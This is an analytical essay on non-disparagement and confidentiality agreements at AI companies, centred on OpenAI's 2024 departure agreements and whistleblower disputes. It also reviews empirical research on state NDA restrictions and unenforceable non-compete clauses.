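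The June document is also hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Piper in May that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". If former employees working for competitors had already been eligible, OpenAI would have had no exclusion to end in June. The spokesperson may have been thinking of sales outside the official tender offers, or only of the price.

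Despite the equal limits, OpenAI favored current staff when many people wanted to sell. In the SoftBank sale that December, it guaranteed each former employee $2 million, no more than their old limit. Still, favoring current staff is a reasonable way to use a tender offer to retain them, and it doesn't single out critics.

OpenAI had sometimes let current staff donate vested equity to charity, which brings tax benefits, but had told people that former staff might not get the same chance. CNBC also noted that the June document left unclear whether this would continue. The issue matters more at OpenAI than at most companies because some of its safety researchers plan to give away much of what they earn. The former employee at METR had pledged to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, but the company would not allow a direct donation of the units.

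### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June, less than two weeks after the release memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while governments have little oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help because many of the risks are not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

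1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

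OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. Its wording is still well chosen, because "hindering" a vested benefit includes shutting a critic out of a tender offer, even if nothing is cancelled. The fourth principle goes much further than the others. It would have let employees decide for themselves that the internal process had failed, which no company with valuable secrets could easily accept. The signers tried to limit it by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

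The list of signatories is evidence that people were afraid to speak openly. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones. Those two may have been protecting their careers or friendships, or they may not have trusted the release. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

The letter describes no specific incident. Casey Newton's Platformer article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed both what the signers wrote and what they left out. The obvious explanation is the signers' own, that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. But the letter would also lack details if they had general worries and no particular wrongdoing to report. OpenAI's release from non-disparagement clauses could not settle which explanation is right, because it did not free anyone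 to disclose internal facts.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

The next dispute was about reports to the government. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter that "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers sent on 1 July 2024 to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They asked the agency to enforce its rules, chiefly Rule 21F-17, against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. They had also filed a formal complaint, which The Washington Post made public that month.

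The May concessions did not fully answer this complaint, because a company can let former staff criticise it on social media and still have confidentiality terms that make them afraid to send a document to an agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office obtained the letter, said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up and to be paid for their disclosures.

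Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken with OpenAI and asked for records. He wanted copies of any revised agreements and a list of the SEC's investigations of the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's consent to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had given it. He seems to have suspected that employees thought they needed permission. An answer would have been unusually good evidence of deterrence, although the employees most afraid of the company would presumably not have asked for consent. No answer to the letter or outcome of the complaint has come to light.

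Other members of Congress focused on the non-disparagement clauses. In July, five senators, including Schatz and Luján, sent OpenAI questions about safety and employment. They asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and set a deadline of 13 August, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*. Kwon replied on 31 July. He promised not to enforce the agreements unless they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). OpenAI had said the same in May, so his letter formalised the promise but did not extend it.

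Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) also wrote to Altman that July. They described the Right to Warn letter as an announcement that its signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter does not contain those words, and its signers addressed AI companies in general, mentioning OpenAI only beside their names. The mistake does not affect Warren and Trahan's point about vested equity, but it makes the letter sound like a sharper attack on OpenAI than it was.

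### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published a version of its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). A longer, later version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, has separate sections on AI safety concerns and on reporting outside the company, and describes how OpenAI handles safety concerns as distinct from reports of misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among leading AI companies. AIWI knows the subject better than most, but it also contributed to the improvement it praises, since it and a group of experts had evaluated the 2024 version and given OpenAI detailed feedback.

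The policy partly meets the four principles. OpenAI already had an anonymous reporting line when the Right to Warn signers asked for such a channel, but they wanted one that reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, which offers little reassurance to an employee who suspects the legal department. Certain issues may go to the board's audit committee.

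OpenAI did not accept the fourth principle. It distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. This was the more important restriction by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

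### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

The public heard from insiders again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she was one of three witnesses on the day she testified who suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. A contract can't normally stop a witness from testifying truthfully, so her testimony is weak evidence of whether former staff feel free to speak in other settings.

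The lawyers also questioned a witness on the other side about his equity. Under cross-examination, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). A large holding makes an insider's praise less persuasive, though it does not mean that Achiam's evidence was false. It might also make an insider's criticism more persuasive, because the critic would be speaking against their own financial interest.

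The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and the verdict did not resolve any questions about the departure agreements.

### Whether the agreements kept people quiet

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people did not sign. If so, this fits equally well with a bluff and with a threat that silenced nearly everyone and so never had to be carried out. How OpenAI treated people who refused would be better evidence. Kokotajlo's case cannot provide it, because he resigned in April and the scandal forced OpenAI to back down before his 60 days would have run out. The company's statement implies that other people refused and kept their units, but the public does not know how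 many did or whether any of them missed a tender offer.

It is also unclear how many people signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 may have, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It invited others to come forward, so that continued silence would be more telling. The estimate was based on an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of signatures, and three prominent people had to be removed from the paper's examples because they had never signed.

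They also suspected that OpenAI had not sent the release to everyone. Piper disagreed. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others confirmed it. She found that people who had left before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking. Her sample was small and consisted of people willing to talk to a journalist. Even so, her explanation seems more likely, because keeping hundreds of people bound would have been hard to hide and would have gained OpenAI little. Hilton suggested several ordinary reasons for former employees' silence, among them that most people do not want to be part of a controversy and are not inclined to criticise a former employer.

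The most detailed account by a signer gives the threat to equity very little weight. The former employee at METR had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest, and was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to them that the company could take it back or block a sale. They could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. Having signed did have some effect, because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps promises. But they thought other pressures did more to suppress criticism:

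- confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw inside the company
- the informal power of AI companies, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues
- many researchers' wish to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

This is the memory of one person, who had already sold all their equity and so had less to fear than most. But that person supported stronger protections for whistleblowers and had no obvious reason to play down the threat. The account also suggests that people may stay quiet because they feel honour-bound by a promise, even if they hold no equity.

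The evidence is firmer for the effect of the secrecy clause. Because of the contract, the early employee waited for permission before mentioning the release, even though the statement was true and harmless. This is a clear chilling effect, though far less serious than suppressing a warning about a dangerous product.

If the agreements had been holding back a great deal of criticism, much of it should have come out in the months after OpenAI lifted them. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter. One of them, Kokotajlo, had never signed the agreement, and the other six are about 1% of the 500 possible signers. Kokotajlo went on criticising the company, as he had been free to do all along. That August he told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

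This modest response suggests that the non-disparagement clause was not the main thing keeping people quiet. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI left the other restraints in place. Confidentiality still applied, and the company still ran the share sales. Many of the 500 had probably never worked on anything that worried them, and some criticism had come out while the agreements were still in force. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on long-term risks, wrote on the day of the first Vox story that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It is unclear whether he had signed anything by then.

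Even an agreement that changed nobody's behaviour could do harm, because outsiders could not know that it had changed nothing. The list of former staff included people who had gone on to lead work at the American and British AI safety institutes, which test companies' models. If one of them said nothing critical about OpenAI, a reader would probably assume that they had no serious criticism. Hilton replied that people in these posts usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, and that several of the posts require them to give up their equity. This is a fair reason to doubt that the agreements distorted their official work, but it does not address the complaint about secrecy. The public could not judge the matter for itself because the signers were not free to mention what they had signed.

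Two years later, in July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity in the company made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He seems to have been worried about its value and when he could sell it, not necessarily about retaliation. In the same interview he talked openly about the weak economics of AI companies, which suggests he was not trying to protect the share price.

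## What happened when US states limited non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI's release of its former staff was a small and incomplete test of whether non-disparagement clauses keep people quiet. A much larger test came when thirteen US states limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020, and economists compared what employees said about their employers before and after. The best-known study, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), found that employees in three of these states wrote more negative reviews after the law changed, and hid less about themselves in those reviews. But the reviews were anonymous and mostly about ordinary working life, so the results apply only partly to an engineer who wants to warn people about a dangerous product.

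In this research "NDA" covers both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, because the data do not distinguish between them.

### How common NDAs are

By one widely used estimate, 57% of US workers had an NDA in 2017, and 88% of companies used them with at least some staff. The 57% is the top of the range that Arnow-Richman and colleagues cite. According to *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it includes people who were only "probably" bound, so some of them may have been guessing.

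The estimate comes from 33,000 people who used Payscale, a website that estimates what a person could earn. They had a reason to answer accurately, since a wrong answer could spoil their own estimate, but people who look up their pay are not a random sample of workers. An early draft of the published article, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), breaks the answers down by industry. These are some of the figures:

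| Industry | Workers with an NDA |
|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 70.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 70.1% |
| Information | 65.3% |
| Manufacturing | 57.2% |
| Health care and social assistance | 55.8% |
| Retail | 50.5% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 44.0% |
| Construction | 41.3% |

### Why a change in the law is better evidence

Sockin and colleagues first tested whether NDAs silence people by comparing industries that use them more with industries that use them less. They used reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. Industries where NDAs were 10 percentage points more common had ratings about 0.09 stars higher out of five.

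NDAs might raise ratings by keeping bad reviews off the site. They might also raise them by protecting trade secrets, which could make a company more profitable and lead it to share some of the profit with its staff. Or the link might exist only because finance and technology companies, which pay well, use a lot of NDAs. When the researchers compared reviews that the same person had written of different employers, the gap shrank to about 0.03 stars. Differences between reviewers can't explain that remaining gap, though it could still come from differences between the jobs.

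A new law helps because it changes what NDAs can do without changing which companies use them. Suppose average ratings fall from 3.60 to 3.58 in a state that limits NDAs. Over the same period they rise from 3.50 to 3.53 in a state that does not. The estimated effect of the law is the first change minus the second:

−0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05 stars.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works even though the two states started at different levels, as long as ratings would have moved in the same way in both if neither had changed its law. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether ratings in the two states moved together before the law changed.

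The states that limited NDAs also passed other reforms at about the same time, such as harassment training and limits on forced arbitration. If these made workplaces better, they would have raised ratings and hidden part of the effect. Sockin and colleagues therefore added a third comparison, between industries with many NDAs and industries with few. Continuing the invented example:

| | Change in the state with the new law | Change in the other state | Difference |
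|---|---|---|---|
| Industries with many NDAs | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Industries with few NDAs | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The other reforms seem to have raised ratings by 0.03 stars where NDAs were rare. If they had the same effect where NDAs were common, the limits on NDAs must have lowered ratings there by 0.08 stars to produce the net drop of 0.05.

### The three state laws

Many states passed laws on sexual harassment in these years. Sockin and colleagues chose the three that went furthest in stopping employers from using employment contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work:

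- **California**, from 1 January 2019. An employer could no longer require a non-disparagement agreement that stopped staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, either as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus. The law also applied to agreements that people had already signed.
- **New Jersey**, from 18 March 2019. Employment contracts could no longer hide the details of claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. This was the narrowest of the three laws and did not apply to older contracts.
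- **Illinois**, from 1 January 2020. Employers could no longer impose terms that stopped staff from making truthful statements about alleged unlawful employment practices. The law left out terms for which the employee had received something in return, and it did not apply to older contracts.

All three also banned retaliation against employees who used their new freedom to speak. None gave employees a general right to criticise their employer, and companies could still use NDAs to protect trade secrets.

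### What employees wrote on Glassdoor

The 2022 draft used about 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 and compared California, Illinois and New Jersey with the rest of the country. Reviewers give the employer one to five stars and describe its pros and cons, and they can leave out their job title and location. Sockin had once worked at Glassdoor and knew its data well, according to the Star Tribune.

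The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the published results. Sojourner works at the institute. Most of the estimates are slightly larger than in the draft:

| Outcome after the laws changed | 2022 draft | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −4.7% | about −6% |
| Reviews that mention harassment | +22% | +24% |
| Length of the "cons" section | +8% | about +8% |
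| Length of the "pros" section | No clear change | No change |
| Advice to management | +3% | +6% |
| Negative reviewers who hide their job title | −23% | Less concealment |

The average rating in the draft was 3.48 stars, so a fall of 6% is about 0.2 stars, which is noticeable but not dramatic. The 22% rise in mentions of harassment started from a low level. In the draft, 1.9% of reviews used words such as "bully" or "harass", so the rise means about four more such reviews in every thousand.

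The headline figure for ratings also assumes that the laws' effect rises in a straight line with an industry's NDA use. In the draft, the plain comparison between states showed a fall of only 1.2%. The 4.7% is the estimated difference between an industry with average NDA use (60%) and a hypothetical one with none. No industry in the data was below 41%, so much of that figure is extrapolation. The estimated difference between construction and professional services, the two ends of the actual range, is about 0.08 stars, or 2%. The published 6% probably comes from a similar calculation.

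The reviews fit the theory that employees had been holding back. In the draft, the share of five-star reviews fell by 14.5%, while one-star reviews rose by 16%. Reviewers wrote more about the bad side of their jobs but no more about the good side. According to the Upjohn Institute, ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ratings, where one would expect the most suppressed complaints. The draft also reported more negative reviews at companies with above-average ratings, so the concentration at low-rated companies is less settled than the overall fall.

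The drop in concealment is harder to explain in other ways. People who leave harsh reviews have good reason to hide their job titles, so an increase in harsh reviews should normally bring more concealment. Instead, reviewers became harsher and hid less about themselves. The change was also larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. Both findings are what one would expect if people had become less afraid of being caught.

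Sockin and colleagues could not see when the events in a review had happened, so they could not rule out that workplaces had got worse. They think this unlikely, because a law that makes misconduct harder to hide gives companies less reason to allow it. They also checked whether employers were planting fake reviews and found no sign that this explained the results.

### Complaints to government agencies

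A complaint to a regulator is a more serious step than an online review. In the 2022 draft, sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, rose by 26% after the laws changed. Charges rose by 33% among men and by 16% among women, though the increase among women was not statistically significant. More women had already begun filing in the year before the laws took effect, which suggests that rising complaints may have prompted the laws as well as resulted from them. The EEOC data do not identify the industry, which ruled out comparing industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rare.

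Sockin and colleagues also counted the inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out in response to complaints. These rose by 43%, but the estimate was so imprecise that the rise could have been due to chance. It also came a year late, when the pandemic was giving employees many new reasons to complain about safety. In the published abstract, they rely on the Glassdoor reviews and do not mention either agency.

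A newer paper gives better support for the effect on safety complaints. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang compared facilities in states that restricted NDAs with facilities in states that did not, and found a significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers. This result is probably the most relevant to whether contracts suppress warnings, because these employees were reporting physical danger to an authority that could act on it. However, the paper is still a draft, and the dangers were the kind that OSHA already regulates, such as unsafe machinery.

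### Safety, hiring and possible costs

If employees speak more freely, employers may have to treat them better. deHaan and colleagues tested this in a May 2026 paper that they call an early draft. They defined NDA laws more loosely than Sockin and colleagues did, which gave them 13 states to study. They mostly compared branches of the same company in different states, which removes the influence of company-wide factors such as a bad year or a new chief executive.

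Companies filled vacancies about 2% faster after the laws changed, according to an analysis of about 50 million job advertisements from 2015 to 2022. The average vacancy lasted 37 days, so 2% is less than a day. The estimate was about 3% in a comparison of neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where local economic conditions should be similar.

The changes in working conditions were larger. Injuries fell by about 6%, and companies committed fewer safety and employment violations. Staff turnover fell by about one percentage point, from around 22%. Workplaces were improving by these measures, which is evidence against the idea that Glassdoor reviews became harsher because conditions had got worse.

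But total hours worked also fell by about 4%. deHaan and colleagues count this as a further improvement in conditions, but it could also explain much of the drop in injuries, since injuries per hour fell by only about 2.5%. Several of the 13 states, including California and New York, had long pandemic restrictions, which could have reduced both hours and injuries regardless of the NDA laws. The researchers got nearly the same vacancy result when they left out 2020, but the pandemic is more likely to have distorted the results for injuries and hours.

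The hiring effect was also weakest for the kinds of jobs that AI companies mostly offer. Vacancies for less skilled work closed about 2.4% faster, while the change for highly skilled work was smaller and not statistically significant. There was no measurable effect on remote jobs. deHaan and colleagues suggest that skilled applicants have other ways to learn what a company is like. If so, a researcher considering a job at a leading AI company may already have heard about its problems from friends despite its NDAs, but the public and regulators usually don't have such contacts.

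The Persistent's *Banning NDAs May Be Backfiring For Women Hoping to be Hired* describes research on roughly 85,000 venture-backed start-ups, which suggests that limits on NDAs may have discouraged some of them from hiring women. That would be a bad side effect, but it would also suggest that these employers expected employees to say more under the new laws, since they would otherwise have had no reason to change whom they hired.

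Critics also predicted that victims of harassment would suffer if companies could no longer pay for their silence. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), at Stanford, summarises a study of California's STAND Act, which limits secret settlements of harassment and assault claims. The study did not find the dramatic harms critics had predicted, and it found that forced silence had left some survivors isolated, afraid of enforcement and struggling to find work. This weakens the argument that employees generally gain from being able to sell their silence, though some people may still prefer a private settlement.

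### Whether the limits on NDAs caused the change

The three laws both limited NDAs and banned retaliation, so employees may have spoken up because they no longer feared being sued or because they no longer feared being fired. Comparing industries solves part of this problem. The ban on retaliation covered employees with and without NDAs, so if it affected both groups equally, the comparison would cancel out its effect.

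The ban on retaliation may not have affected all industries equally, though. Industries with many NDAs also tend to pay more, and people with well-paid jobs have more to lose from retaliation. The ban could therefore have encouraged financial analysts more than builders, and the difference would have looked like an effect of limiting NDAs. A company that drops its non-disparagement clause but can still fire its critics might see a much smaller change than these studies suggest.

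Anti-SLAPP laws let a judge quickly throw out a lawsuit brought over public speech, and they do not change employment contracts. deHaan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Böke and co-authors, who found that these laws led employees to make more credible negative disclosures about their workplaces. This supports the idea that contracts deter people through the threat of a lawsuit, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in California, Illinois and New Jersey came from limiting NDAs.

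The #MeToo movement is another possible explanation. It began in October 2017, when the New York Times reported that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had harassed employees for decades, and it led many people to speak about misconduct for the first time. If the movement had a larger effect in California's NDA-heavy industries than elsewhere, that effect could be mistaken for the effect of the 2019 law. Sockin and colleagues tested this and found that ratings in the affected industries dropped in the three months after the Weinstein story, but the drop then faded, with little evidence that it lasted until the laws took effect.

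News coverage still seems to have played a part. Articles about NDAs peaked in the three states in the year before each law took effect. When the researchers accounted for this coverage, the estimated effect on ratings shrank by 20% and the effect on concealment by 27%. Some employees may therefore have responded to hearing that NDAs were controversial rather than to a change in their own contract.

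Among individual states, the effect was clear in California, which had the broadest law, and too weak to detect in New Jersey, which had the narrowest. This pattern supports the researchers' conclusion, although New Jersey supplied only 2.5% of the reviews, which could also explain why no effect was detected there. The Illinois result is harder to explain because the state's law did not touch existing contracts. Most people already working there in 2020 still had the same NDA as before, yet ratings fell there too. They may have assumed that the law protected them. But the law took effect only about two months before the pandemic, when finance and technology staff began working from home and builders mostly did not. If that affected reviews differently in Illinois than in other states, even the three-way comparison would produce a wrong estimate of the law's effect.

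Because only three states' laws were studied, the result is also more likely to be due to chance than one might expect from millions of reviews. Sockin and colleagues repeated their analysis 500 times, each time treating three randomly chosen states as if they had passed the laws. In about 5% of these repetitions, the made-up laws appeared to lower ratings by more than the real ones did. The main result is therefore right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and less certain than the draft's main tables imply.

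Sockin and colleagues put ten of the states that deHaan and colleagues treat as having limited NDAs in their comparison group, because those states' laws were weaker. If these weaker laws also encouraged people to speak, the real effect is larger than the estimate. When Sockin and colleagues compared the three states only with states that had weaker laws, the fall in ratings was about the same, but the drop in concealment was no longer statistically significant.

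The evidence makes it likely that broad NDAs keep some employees from saying negative things, though the size of the effect is much less certain. #MeToo, the pandemic and chance can each account for some of the findings, but none easily explains why reviewers became harsher and less secretive at the same time, mainly in industries with many NDAs.

### From anonymous reviews to warnings

Glassdoor reviewers take a much smaller risk than most whistleblowers because their names do not appear. According to *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023), over 40% also leave out details such as their job title or how long they have worked at the company. They still take some risk because over 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote a review, mostly without success. If NDAs deter people even from anonymous reviews, they probably deter some people from speaking under their own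 names too.

Removing an NDA might not produce many more named warnings. An anonymous reviewer may have little to fear except the contract, so a new law can remove most of the risk, but a named critic can still lose a job, unvested equity and the goodwill of future employers. Sockin and colleagues did not measure what reviewers stood to lose, and few reviewers can have held millions of dollars in stock, as some AI researchers do.

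Anonymous reviews might even replace more useful reports. deHaan and colleagues cite a study by Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti, who found that Glassdoor reviews about safety led to fewer OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers, and that employers did not improve safety afterwards. An employee who has complained online may feel that they have done their part. Cheng and colleagues found that inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose after states limited NDAs, so this substitution evidently did not cancel out the benefit. But if reviews can replace reports, a rise in negative reviews is not, on its own, evidence of more whistleblowing.

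News coverage is closer to the public warnings that companies most want to prevent. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) studied whether the laws affected press coverage of companies in a working paper, *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*. It is cited by deHaan and colleagues as evidence that coverage increased. Employees may have become more willing to talk to reporters, but Holstead and colleagues note that journalists may also have tried harder to get information from them, which would raise coverage even if employees were no more willing to talk than before.

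The misconduct these laws cover also differs from the dangers that worry people at AI companies. The laws protect people who disclose harassment, discrimination and, in California, other unlawful acts in the workplace. Releasing a risky AI model may not break any law. An engineer who wanted to describe the risk in detail might have to reveal trade secrets, which all three states still allow NDAs to protect.

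The Glassdoor results suggest that the laws influenced speech beyond what they covered. In the 2022 draft, employees gave lower ratings for pay, career opportunities and work-life balance as well as for senior management. A disappointing salary is usually lawful, so a law about unlawful conduct should have made little difference to what people said about pay. Some employees may have thought the laws protected more than they did, or employees who felt free to report harassment may have also rated the company lower on everything else. Neither effect would reliably encourage someone with a technical safety concern to speak out, because that person would probably ask a lawyer first and learn that the law did not cover it.

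OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but it used lifelong non-disparagement clauses until 2024 despite California's law. The law gave its employees new protection if they wanted to expose harassment, but very little if they wanted to say that a lawful product was unsafe.

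## Why clauses deter even when they are unenforceable or unenforced

Some of the Glassdoor reviewers may have overestimated how much the new state laws protected them. Employees often make the opposite mistake with contracts and think a clause binds them when no court would enforce it. Even those who know a clause is unenforceable may keep quiet, because winning a lawsuit is expensive and a company that has never sued a critic could still do so. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London were asking the company to delete a lifelong ban on criticism, although Google had told them that it did not enforce the ban against former employees.

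### How a doubtful clause keeps people quiet

Someone who wants to criticise a former employer has to guess whether the clause covers the criticism, whether the company would sue and who would win. Reading the contract helps little, because a void clause looks the same as a valid one. A lawyer could advise them for a fee, but probably couldn't be certain either.

Suppose an engineer has left a company and wants to publish a critical essay. The engineer sees a 20% chance of being sued. A defence would cost $150,000, with a 30% chance of losing and owing another $500,000. The expected cost of publishing is:

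20% × ($150,000 + 30% × $500,000) = 20% × $300,000 = $60,000.

If a lawyer convinces the engineer that the clause is worthless and that the company would certainly lose, the expected cost falls to 20% × $150,000, or $30,000. These numbers are invented, but in this example half the deterrent remains even when the engineer knows the company would lose. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs, but the winner seldom recovers everything and has to find the money first.

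A company can choose which critics to sue. It can ignore ten mild ones and sue the one who does the most damage, so the people with the most serious things to say may face the highest risk. A company that has not acted so far may also still do so, as Meta did against Wynn-Williams years after she had signed.

Speaking first is also riskier than speaking later. If a company is willing to sue only one critic, a person who speaks alone bears all the risk of a lawsuit, but each of 50 people who sign a letter together bears 2% of it on average. An office can therefore stay silent even if most people in it would speak once others had.

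A dispute can also affect the engineer's chances of getting another job. A prospective employer who reads about the lawsuit might admire the engineer's courage, or might worry about being the next target. Employers rarely explain rejections, so it is hard to know how often people are turned down for this reason. But the former OpenAI employee at METR did want AI companies to see them as someone who keeps promises.

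### What employees believe about non-compete clauses

The best research on mistaken beliefs about enforceability is about non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave a job. Some states, including California, don't enforce these clauses, so researchers can check whether a clause with no legal force still changes what people do.

Non-competes seem to influence workers even where they are unenforceable. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. People with non-competes changed employers less often, and when they did, they tended to move to companies that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns appeared whether or not a state enforced the clauses. This is a correlation, and companies may use non-competes mostly in jobs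 that people leave less often anyway. Still, legal enforcement can't explain the pattern in states that don't enforce the clauses.

Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, studied whether employees know if non-competes are enforceable. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, roughly 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed they were enforceable, and so did roughly 70% in states that do not enforce them. The small gap suggests that the law where people live has very little to do with what they believe about it.

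Prescott and Starr found that mistakenly believing a non-compete is enforceable likely causes people to pass up better jobs. It also makes them think their employer is more likely to take legal action if they compete.

Telling people the law may be only a partial remedy. In the article's 2022 version, Prescott and Starr describe an experiment that informed employees whether their own non-competes were enforceable. The information affected what employees believed and expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still appeared to be a factor in whether they would take a new job.

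The engineer's calculation suggests one reason is that people can know they would win a lawsuit and still not want to be sued. Some participants may also have doubted what the researchers told them, or felt bound by a promise even if a court wouldn't enforce it. The experiment measured intentions, not actual job changes, so it may have missed people who would have forgotten the clause once a good offer arrived, or lost their nerve.

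Companies have little reason to remove clauses that courts won't enforce, because the worst outcome is usually that a judge ignores them. The Economic Innovation Group reports in a research brief that unenforceable non-competes are common and deter people from joining competitors.

### An experiment with real jobs

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) avoided the problem of intentions by running an experiment with two finance companies. The first made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had no non-compete, some had one on page seven, where such clauses usually go, and some had one on the first page that was also mentioned in the first message and required an extra signature. Later the second company, a competitor, offered the recruiters work. The researchers had required that nobody enforce the clauses, so the recruiters faced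 no legal risk.

Many people never noticed the non-compete when it was on page seven of the contract. Half of those who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page, and recruiters were about as likely to accept the job as they were without a non-compete. When the clause was prominent, acceptances fell by 15%, about as much as they would have after a pay cut of $12 an hour. The researchers found no sign that higher pay made people more willing to accept a non-compete.

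Cowgill and colleagues detected no effect of the non-compete clause on whether recruiters worked for the competitor until the first company sent a message, as the job ended, reminding them of their obligations. After the message, such work fell by 36% among recruiters with the prominent clause and by 52% among those with the hidden one. The exact size of the effect is unclear because the paper's abstract gives the same two percentages for the increase when the clause is removed, whereas reversing a 52% fall would take a 108% rise. The effect also appeared in states where non-competes are unenforceable.

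A company may therefore get much of the benefit of a clause by sending one email on the employee's last day. If the same is true of speech, a routine reminder of "continuing obligations" could silence people who had forgotten what they signed or never read it.

### From competing to criticising

These findings apply to speech only by analogy. Cowgill and colleagues think their framework may extend to NDAs, but their experiment can't test this because every contract contained one. They found that removing the non-compete did not lead recruiters to leak more secrets, and they suggest that NDAs alone may be enough to prevent leaks. That is slightly too strong, since the recruiters might have kept the secrets without an NDA.

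Speech should in some ways be easier to deter than job changes, because a critic usually gets nothing for speaking, while a recruiter who ignores a non-compete gets paid. But a critic can stay anonymous, which someone starting a new job can't easily do. The recruiters' task was also capped at one paid hour, and a researcher with years of experience and a good lawyer may react differently to a reminder.

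The law also treats the two kinds of clause differently. Californian courts don't enforce non-competes, but many non-disparagement clauses are valid at least in part, so a former employee may be right to fear one. Employees are more likely to be mistaken about the exceptions, such as whether they may talk to a regulator or describe harassment.

This is a problem for vague carve-outs. Many contracts say that nothing in them limits the employee's legal rights, but an employee who wrongly believes they have no such rights learns nothing from this. A carve-out that names an agency and says "you may send it documents without asking us" should work better, at least for people who read it. An experiment could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning the wording and then giving people a chance to report a problem. It would also need a group that got a reminder when they left the company, since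 the contract's wording may matter much less than what the company writes to them then.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Some London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have employment contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026, drawing on a Washington Post investigation). Many agreed to the clause as a condition of getting the job (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). OpenAI and Facebook, by contrast, asked for their broad non-disparagement promises only when staff left.

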